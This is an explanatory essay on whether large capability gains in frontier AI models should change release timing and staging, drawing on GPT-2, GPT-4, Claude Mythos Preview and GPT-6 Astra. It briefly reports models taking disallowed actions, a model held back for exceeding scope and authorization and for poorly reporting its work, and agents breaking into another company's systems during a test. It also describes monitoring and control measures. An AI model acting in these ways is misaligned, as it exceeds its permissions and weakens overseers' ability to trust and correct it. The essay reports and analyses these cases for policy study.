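# Whether a capability jump in a frontier AI model should change how labs time and stage its release

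## What a staged release is and what counts as a capability jump

A company that has trained a new AI model must decide who may use it, when, and for what. This decision is hardest for a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, because the skills that make it worth paying for can also help someone do harm. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic faced this decision over Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model (a program that produces text, including computer code). In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports these tests, gives the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for not making it generally available. The company instead gave access to a small number of partners, for defensive security work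 only. It added that its safety framework had not required this restriction. The framework is a set of published rules that tie what Anthropic may do with a model to the model's dangerous capabilities.

A large capability gain changed the release, although no rule required the change. People disagree about whether such a gain is a good reason to change a release, partly because they use the words "release" and "jump" loosely. A release is usually several events spread over months, and a jump can be measured against different things.

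### From the end of training to open weights

Training happens in stages and may have no single clear end. A lab first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The lab saves snapshots of the model during training, and it may keep one version without safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do. Safeguards are measures against misuse or unauthorised action, such as monitoring, identity checks and classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. At this point the model is a file of numbers, called weights, on the lab's own computers. Unless someone steals the weights, the lab can still retrain, restrict or delete the model.

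Then the lab's own staff start using the model, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. It first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. A lab can switch off an internal model at any time, but it can't so easily undo what the model has already done, such as deleting a file or producing a research result that has gone into the next model. This is a practical concern because Anthropic reported rare cases in which its models took actions that it had clearly disallowed.

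Outside testers come next, or at the same time. Much of their work is red teaming, which a US executive order of 2023 defined, in essence, as organised testing that looks for a system's weak points, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks ranging from cyberattacks to loss of human control over the model. The lab can end testers' access at any time, though they keep what they have learned. If testers think that unflattering results will lead the lab to end their early access, they have a reason not to report them. Partly for this reason, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets access.

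Under limited access, vetted people or organisations use the model for real work. The lab knows who they are and can close an account. But closing an account doesn't erase a customer's knowledge of a software flaw they found with the model, and sometimes the model itself leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

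General availability means that any paying or registered user can use the model. The lab can still reverse much of this release because the weights remain on servers it controls. It can tighten a classifier, suspend a function or withdraw the model. But it can't recall what users have already made with the model, and withdrawing it becomes more disruptive as businesses build products on it.

Releasing open weights differs from the earlier stages because anyone can download the weights, and no later decision by the lab affects those copies. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material they choose, and can remove the lab's safeguards this way. Many commercial models never reach this stage.

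In a staged release, a lab opens a model to successively wider groups of users, or adds functions in steps, instead of releasing everything to everyone at once. The intervals between steps give time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, serious research of this kind generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A much shorter interval may still let a lab catch an obvious fault, but it is too short to learn much about effects on society.

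### Three senses of "jump"

A capability jump is an unusually large gain of a new model over earlier ones. Large compared with what, though?

People usually measure a capability jump against the lab's previous best model. Forecasters more often measure it against the trend, asking whether the new model is better than the pace of earlier progress would have predicted for that date. In a third sense, a jump occurs when a model crosses a capability threshold, which means it becomes able to do something dangerous that the lab specified in advance as requiring stronger safeguards. Whether a model crosses a threshold has little to do with the size of the gain.

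These can come apart completely. Suppose a lab scores its models on a 100-point scale. It has released a model every six months, each 10 points better than the one before, and the latest scores 50. The lab also runs a danger test, in which the model must break into a practice company network without help. No model has passed so far. Here are three successors the lab might build:

| Successor | Months since the last model | Gain in points | Gain the trend predicts | Passes the danger test | Jump against |
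|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 30 | 30 | No | The predecessor |
| B | 1 | 5 | Just under 2 | No | The trend |
| C | 6 | 10 | 10 | Yes | The threshold |

Users would find A dramatic because it improves on the last model by three times the usual amount, although extending the past trend in a straight line would have predicted that gain. B looks like a minor update, but it made three months of ordinary progress in one month. C's score would attract no attention, yet C is the only one of the three that can break into the network.

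The lab could have avoided A's jump by releasing two intermediate models. A jump against the predecessor depends partly on the release schedule, so it is a slightly odd basis for setting that schedule. The other two senses have less of this problem, but they need a reliable trend line and a well-chosen danger test, which may not exist.

By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview was a jump in two of these senses. It far outperformed its predecessor in at least one area. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also judged the overall gains to be above its own earlier trend, and attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up its research. It mostly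 did not find that the model had crossed capability thresholds. It concluded that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model, and that the model did not give significant help towards new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found it hard to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, and applied strong safeguards anyway.

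These judgements call for the caution that Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* recommends, since Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain from looking far ahead. A large enough gain can also exceed the range of existing tests. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they could no longer measure it, so the company had to rely more on reading trends, which it described as noisy and backward-looking, and on its staff's impressions.

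### GPT-2, GPT-4 and after

The best-known early staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), which was large for the time, and OpenAI published only a much smaller version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as fake news or phishing emails. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it had decided correctly. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

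OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November (Synced, 2019). OpenAI's earlier posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller models. Before the May release, the company considered factors including how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would build something similar, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller model. It gave selected partners in AI and security early access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) presents the company's reasoning and research from this period.

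Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The average rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would likely need at least 99.9 percent accuracy in real use.

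OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, which is equally consistent with a delay that prevented harm and with a model that was never very dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The company also had not stopped others from building similar models. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and others released larger language models before November. By then OpenAI was continuing with its plan mainly to give the field one complete test case.

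The day after OpenAI announced its plan, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether to withhold the model, but it objected to how OpenAI went about it, particularly to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

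With GPT-4, the wait came before any public release. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and launched it in March 2023. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch. One reason for the wait was the fear that a launch would set off a race in which labs lowered their standards. The company hired expert forecasters to study this risk, and they predicted that a further delay would reduce it. OpenAI does not say how much of the six months was deliberate delay and how much was work the product needed anyway.

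More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but did poorly at turning them into attacks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found it ineffective. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require fine-tuning and access to the final version. The best-known outside test of GPT-4 therefore covered an earlier version than the one released, and labs that change a model after testing still have this problem. OpenAI presented the launch as a compromise, with "learning from deployment" as one of the aims.

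Labs have since moved from staging by model size to staging by user and function. A lab keeps one large model on its own servers and varies who may use it and what the safeguards let through. Outside testing has also become more regular. OpenAI has used external red teams for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and government institutes now test models too. Labs have also begun to treat their own use of a model as a stage of release and to set rules for it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and announced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders have little means of checking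 such pauses, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter techtrenches.dev, emphasizes.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director when it withheld GPT-2, and he ran Anthropic when it withheld Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had already produced working attacks on real software, whereas GPT-2's dangers were largely forecasts about persuasive text. Some commentators nonetheless took the parallel between the two decisions as a sign of hype.

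People now take four competing positions on what a lab should do with a model like that. Advocates of early and frequent release want labs to put models out in small steps, so that society never faces a large gain all at once and labs learn from real use. Others would ignore the size of the gain and restrict a model only when it crosses a danger threshold set in advance. Supporters of a defender-first policy would give the model to the people who protect important systems before likely attackers can get it. Still others think a lab should also slow its own training and internal use of new models when capabilities rise quickly, because limits on outside release are not enough.

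## The case for releasing early, often and in small steps

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of early and frequent release, which it calls iterative deployment. A lab releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to the next model, which should follow soon and be only somewhat better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines there as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

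Altman did not want the world to meet powerful AI systems suddenly and have only one chance to handle them well. He expected people, governments and the economy to cope better if they could get used to weaker systems first, while the stakes were low. Scott Alexander restates the idea in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, saying that preparation is easier when change is gradual and people have concrete AIs to think about.

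By 2025 OpenAI's case for this policy relied on a forecast that AI progress would stay fairly smooth. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it had once pictured AGI as a sudden moment when systems that solve toy problems turn into systems that change the world. If that were right, a lab could do little beforehand except rehearse, and it would make sense to treat weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each more useful than the last, so experience with the current one is the best preparation for the next.

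### The argument in steps

Put together, OpenAI's statements amount to roughly this argument:

1. Developers will go on building more capable models, and stopping them forever is neither possible nor desirable.
2. People and institutions adapt to a new capability mainly by using it and by seeing others use it.
3. Real use exposes faults and kinds of misuse that a lab's own tests miss.
4. While models are still fairly weak, these faults do little damage and people can repair it.
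5. If a lab withholds its models but keeps improving them, a gap grows between what AI can do and what society has met in use. When the lab finally releases something, the public meets the whole gap at once.
6. So a lab should release each improvement soon after it is ready, and keep the steps small.

The gap between what AI can already do and what people are used to is usually called a capability overhang. In a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman makes a related argument about hardware, using the term "compute overhang". If AGI comes late, the world will have accumulated a great deal of computing power, and a developer who finds the right method could apply all of it at once. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI therefore thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for progress after it to be slow. That is an argument for building AGI sooner. A capability overhang is a reason to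 release models a lab has already built, and one can accept it without seeing any reason to hurry the next model.

If the argument is sound, a large jump over the last public model mostly shows that the lab has waited too long. If a lab finds halfway through training that its new model is already far ahead of anything the public has used, it should release a mid-training snapshot or a smaller version before the full model is ready, rather than plan a longer delay.

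This advice is much less useful to a lab that already has the finished model and no intermediate one. The lab can switch off some functions or deliberately train a weaker version, but it is too late to have given the public an intermediate model last year.

### One release or four

In the earlier example, the imaginary lab's latest public model scores 50 on a 100-point scale, and its research will produce a model that scores 90 in 24 months. The lab can release four models, one every six months, each scoring ten points higher than the last, or keep everything in-house until it releases the 90-point model. The table shows how long society has had each part of the gain when the 90-point model comes out.

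| Part of the gain | Month of release, if in four steps | Months to adapt, four steps | Months to adapt, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 60 to 70 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 70 to 80 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 80 to 90 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The value of the extra months depends on how society adapts. Suppose it needs six months to absorb each ten-point gain and can absorb only one at a time. With four releases, society is never more than ten points behind, and it has caught up by month 30. With one release, it starts forty points behind and doesn't catch up until month 48.

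If different people do the work of adapting, society may be able to absorb all the gains at once. Banks, for example, can change how they identify callers while schools change their exams. In that case, society is forty points behind for six months after the single release, or ten points behind for six months after each of the four smaller ones. The total is 240 point-months either way. Small steps still reduce the largest gap from forty points to ten, but they reduce the total only if adaptation slows down when too much arrives together. That probably happens in legislatures and understaffed IT departments, and much less elsewhere.

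Under the four-step plan, people with bad intentions also get the first ten points 18 months earlier. OpenAI accepts this downside because it assumes early models can't do much harm.

### How well the premises hold up

Society can sometimes adapt to a capability before anyone releases it. In *Read TIME's Full Interview With OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman talked to Edward Felsenthal about criminals who imitate a relative's voice on the phone to demand a ransom. In 2023 he proposed to start telling people that this was coming, and he was confident that society could adapt. A lab could give such a warning through a public demonstration, without releasing the model. But people may dismiss a warning about something they have never tried, and a demonstration can only cover uses that the lab has thought of.

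Release also doesn't guarantee use. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it as "immense". This overhang existed even though OpenAI had released models frequently throughout those years, though it would presumably have been larger without the releases. Society could use the 18 months in the table to adapt, but much of that time may pass without anyone doing so.

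The claim that real use exposes hidden faults has better support. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed, and cites this as support for iterative deployment. However, OpenAI monitored these internal users and could pause their access. The result is good evidence against relying on tests alone, but much weaker evidence for general availability. With many more users, a public release will expose faults that employees miss, but some users will exploit those faults instead of reporting them.

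I'd expect the most trouble from the premise that mistakes are cheap.

Releasing early to learn from use was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, whose typical failure was a wrong or offensive answer. With a model that can turn software flaws into working attacks, the first failure a lab learns from might be an attack that shuts down a hospital. If the lab has published the weights, it can no longer restrict that model. OpenAI partly accepts this in its 2025 account, where it asks developers who share weights to consider how a malicious party could modify the model. The argument for early release is therefore much stronger for hosted models, which a lab can still restrict, than for open-weight ones.

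Small steps by one lab may also prompt rivals to move faster. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, replying to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, thought that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race between labs, and suspected that profit was part of the reason for releasing it. This is only an impression, but the forecasters OpenAI hired before GPT-4's launch also thought that a longer delay would reduce the risk of a race. Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

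If competition speeds up the work in the example, so that the lab reaches 90 points in month 16 instead of month 24, the four releases are four months apart. Society then has 12, 8 and 4 months with the first three parts of the gain before the strongest model arrives. If it needs six months to absorb each part, every new model comes out before society has absorbed the last one. Several labs releasing in turn would have a similar effect, because three labs that each release every six months can together release a new model every two months.

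Small steps give society more time only if something also limits the overall pace, and one lab can't do that by choosing smaller steps. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

### Is withholding marketing?

Some critics doubt that labs have good reasons to withhold models. After Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused it of "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, provided he picks you as a customer. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea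 unei bombe*, which relays the remarks from Business Insider, Altman agreed that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release, but said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and has issued many warnings himself. According to Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic*, he has signed letters about the risk of human extinction and asked the US Congress for regulation. The joke about the price is also wrong about who paid whom, at least for the launch. Anthropic was giving its partners $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Platformer also describes security experts who took the model seriously, and attributes its dangerous skills to the kind of general improvements other labs were also making. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented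 the danger to sell a product, and suggests that other labs would soon have models with similar skills.

A warning can be both true and good for sales, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether it was right to limit access. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), on his blog On my Om, the technology writer Om Malik makes the more useful objection that Anthropic asks the public to accept its account of the model instead of checking it. Limited access makes this worse, since most people who might dispute the company's claims can't use the model. But a lab could meet the objection by giving independent testers access, without releasing the model to everyone.

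### Who holds the power when a lab withholds a model

Altman also objects that limited access concentrates power. A lab that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it, as do the partners it selects. They get better code, faster research and earlier warning of security flaws than everyone else. If each model helps build the next, their advantage can grow with each one. The lab also decides who is trustworthy enough to have access.

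In July 2026 Altman said he was "terrified" that people would use real fears about AI to justify leaving it to a small group, according to Samaa TV's *Sam Altman says AI progress may need to slow for public safety*. In September he named both concentrated power and loss of control as dangers to avoid, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In October he told Politico that letting a single lab hold AI and hand out its benefits would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off", even in return for a world without major hacks or scams. He objects because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad with the technology, as The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* reports.

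Weighing good uses against bad ones works for scams, where each bad use does limited harm, but works poorly where a single bad use could outweigh millions of good ones. Altman accepts a limit of this kind. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made an exception for the gravest dangers, such as AI systems largely escaping human control. Anthropic replied to Politico that its proposed rules apply only to frontier models. That is only a partial answer, since an advantage would matter most at the frontier.

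General availability doesn't spread power as widely as Altman implies, either. If a model runs on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI still sets the price and the rules. Users gain control only if the weights are open. Advocates of open-weight models want people to be able to run, study and adapt a model without anyone's permission, and they see a lab's promise of broad access as something the lab can withdraw. Their position on power is more consistent than OpenAI's, but it leaves no way to correct a mistaken release. OpenAI takes a middle position. In 2025 it wanted few new rules for most open-source models and said that AI at about that year's level "should diffuse everywhere".

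Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for describing AI as "normal technology", offer a different reason not to worry much about a jump. They argue that AI's harms and benefits depend on how fast people and organisations put it to use, which takes much longer than building a better model. A hospital, for example, has to buy the system, connect it to its records, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. A sudden gain on a test therefore doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the world. OpenAI's 2025 recommendations describe this school of thought as concluding that society will have a chance to adapt and that ordinary public policy should work.

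The argument that AI will spread slowly is convincing for jobs and most of the economy, but less so for attacks. A criminal group doesn't need a procurement process, and it can do damage long before most firms have adopted the model. Slow diffusion may make things worse if a hospital takes a year to install the tools that would protect it. A supporter of the "normal technology" view can answer that attackers also need money, skill and organisation, which a model doesn't fully supply. A lab can test how much of these a new model replaces, and the result matters more for release than the average speed of adoption.

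### Does OpenAI still follow its own doctrine?

OpenAI has itself moved towards limited releases, such as that of GPT-6 Astra, which it opened first to selected organisations in September 2026. This is consistent with what it wrote earlier. In the 2023 essay, OpenAI warned that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. In the 2025 account, it named some alternatives to a full release, such as limiting a model to trusted users or releasing tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

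In 2025 OpenAI presented its decision to withhold GPT-2 as outsized caution from a time when it still expected a sudden leap. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already in the spirit of iterative deployment. OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months, which supports his view. If he is right, limited access has been part of iterative deployment from the start, and OpenAI went back to an old practice in 2026.

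OpenAI's later statements about development are harder to reconcile with the doctrine. Shortly before Astra's release, Altman wrote that the world needed to see how models perform in real use, but also that OpenAI was slowing work on later models to leave enough time for safety, according to The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) called it imperative to keep building smarter AI and praised competition for helping to prevent concentrated power. But it also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*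 (2026).

In 2025 OpenAI expected to learn how to make the next system safe by deploying the current one. The November proposal partly reverses that order. Deployment can still supply some of the evidence, but a developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate before it goes further. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards for this so that cautious labs don't fall behind, an idea close to the joint limit it suggested in 2023. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* also quotes Altman as saying it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four. The last four years began with ChatGPT, and iterative deployment was OpenAI's policy for most of them.

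The limited releases refine iterative deployment, while the proposed limits on development depart from it. The harder problem is that OpenAI promised in 2023 to change course but did not name a measurement or level of danger that would trigger the change. OpenAI can therefore describe either a broad or a narrow release as iterative deployment, and outsiders can't tell whether it is following the policy.

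## The case for fixed danger thresholds instead of the size of the jump

Labs write safety frameworks to fill gaps like the one in OpenAI's 2023 promise to change course. Before a dangerous model exists, the lab lists the abilities that would worry it and the safeguards each would require. When it has a new model, it checks whether the model has any of those abilities and whether the safeguards for them work. The size of the jump from the last model doesn't affect the release decision.

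An attacker benefits from what a model can do, whether the lab reached that capability in one release or five. In the earlier example of three possible successors, a lab that delayed models because of large gains would delay model A, which can't break into a company network, and release model C, which can. A lab with a threshold for network attacks would release A and delay C. It would also catch a danger that builds up over several releases, none of them large enough to look like a jump.

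### From test to decision

The lab starts by testing the model for particular dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists the features that labs' frameworks share. One is an intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate what the model can do. In practice this means giving the model tools and many attempts, and often using a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

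Then the lab compares the results with its thresholds. A threshold usually describes an ability and doesn't specify a score. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Labs can't test this directly, so they run safer tests of related skills, and experts judge whether the combined results indicate that the model has the ability.

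If the model has crossed a threshold, the lab must have the matching safeguards in place before it goes ahead. For example, under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had crossed one, provided it had added the stronger safeguards and confirmed that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

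OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, because a system that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous even on the lab's own computers.

### Where the size of a gain still counts

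Labs do use the size of a gain to decide when to test. Anthropic's original 2023 policy based the timing of its tests on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If a lab uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. The policy required Anthropic to run its full set of tests each time effective compute grew fourfold and after every three months of improvements made after the main training.

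The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should raise the alarm at one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear. A model just below that level could then quadruple its effective compute before the next tests and still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) below the danger point.

A trigger based on growth in effective compute makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold in a year. A lab that tests after every fourfold increase would then test about every seven and a half months, since log 4 ÷ log 9 is 0.63 years. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the lab would test at intervals of less than four months, whereas a fixed calendar would keep it testing at the old pace.

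In 2024, however, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It dropped the sixfold figure that October. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of quality.

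The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no compute multiple. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model in internal use, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to analyse a jump publicly, but not to delay a release because of it.

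In one place, the policy uses a jump relative to the trend as a danger threshold. This threshold, for automated research, covers AI systems that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The test for the second is whether progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that further acceleration will follow, so a fast gain matters here because it may be a sign of faster gains to come. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help.

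OpenAI's framework also leaves some room for jumps, because it covers minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable. Such updates might otherwise have skipped the full evaluation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI keeps a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, which requires it to revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's capabilities.

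Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the early 2025 version, the company said it intended to test its most powerful models regularly, and also any that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. As at the other two labs, a large gain is a reason to test, but the safeguards depend on the danger thresholds.

### What became of Anthropic's pledge to pause

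Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of the policy, that commitment is no longer unconditional. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence on safety.

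Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have made that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a rival is close behind and the rival's safeguards are poor or unknown, which seems to be the situation it is most likely to face. However, in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

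One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that the original text had clearly read as unconditional. Anthropic has a reasonable argument about what a lone pause would achieve, but much of the appeal of a threshold is that outsiders can work out from the test results what the lab will do. Under version 3, they would also need to know what Anthropic believes about its rivals.

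### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept its framework's rule for Critical models and first had to apply it in August 2026. It had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February. In July, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra, which was still in development, was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

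On 18 August OpenAI reported a wider slowdown, which included a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes the new monitoring, in which automated detectors watch the model at work and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

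The Critical designation followed on 1 September. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that were still unknown. In expert-led tests, it produced a file that took over the host computer when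 a well-protected browser opened it. It also combined several operating-system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards matched these abilities. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers to block harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, and it set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk. It also extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to outside users' work.

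OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited number of organisations. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers were to get access over the next few days, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, and OpenAI had announced nothing for free users.

The general version refuses tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. The advanced cybersecurity functions followed a slower schedule. A small group of testers was to get them first, then customers of Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for vetted security specialists. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to selected customers in another tier, Daybreak Red. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved customers in that tier were to get it over the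 following weeks.

So within days of the launch, an ordinary subscriber could use Astra to edit a spreadsheet, while a hospital's security team without special access couldn't use it to build a test attack on the hospital's own software. OpenAI accepted this drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

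Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had given no original release date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days the threshold added. The threshold's effect on what the public version will do is much easier to see.

### Holding a model back for its behaviour

In late September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about its work. OpenAI did not blame a new dangerous ability. The model already on sale was at the Critical level, and GPT-6.1 was a modest update, judging by its version number, so a rule that delayed releases only for large capability gains would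 probably have let it through.

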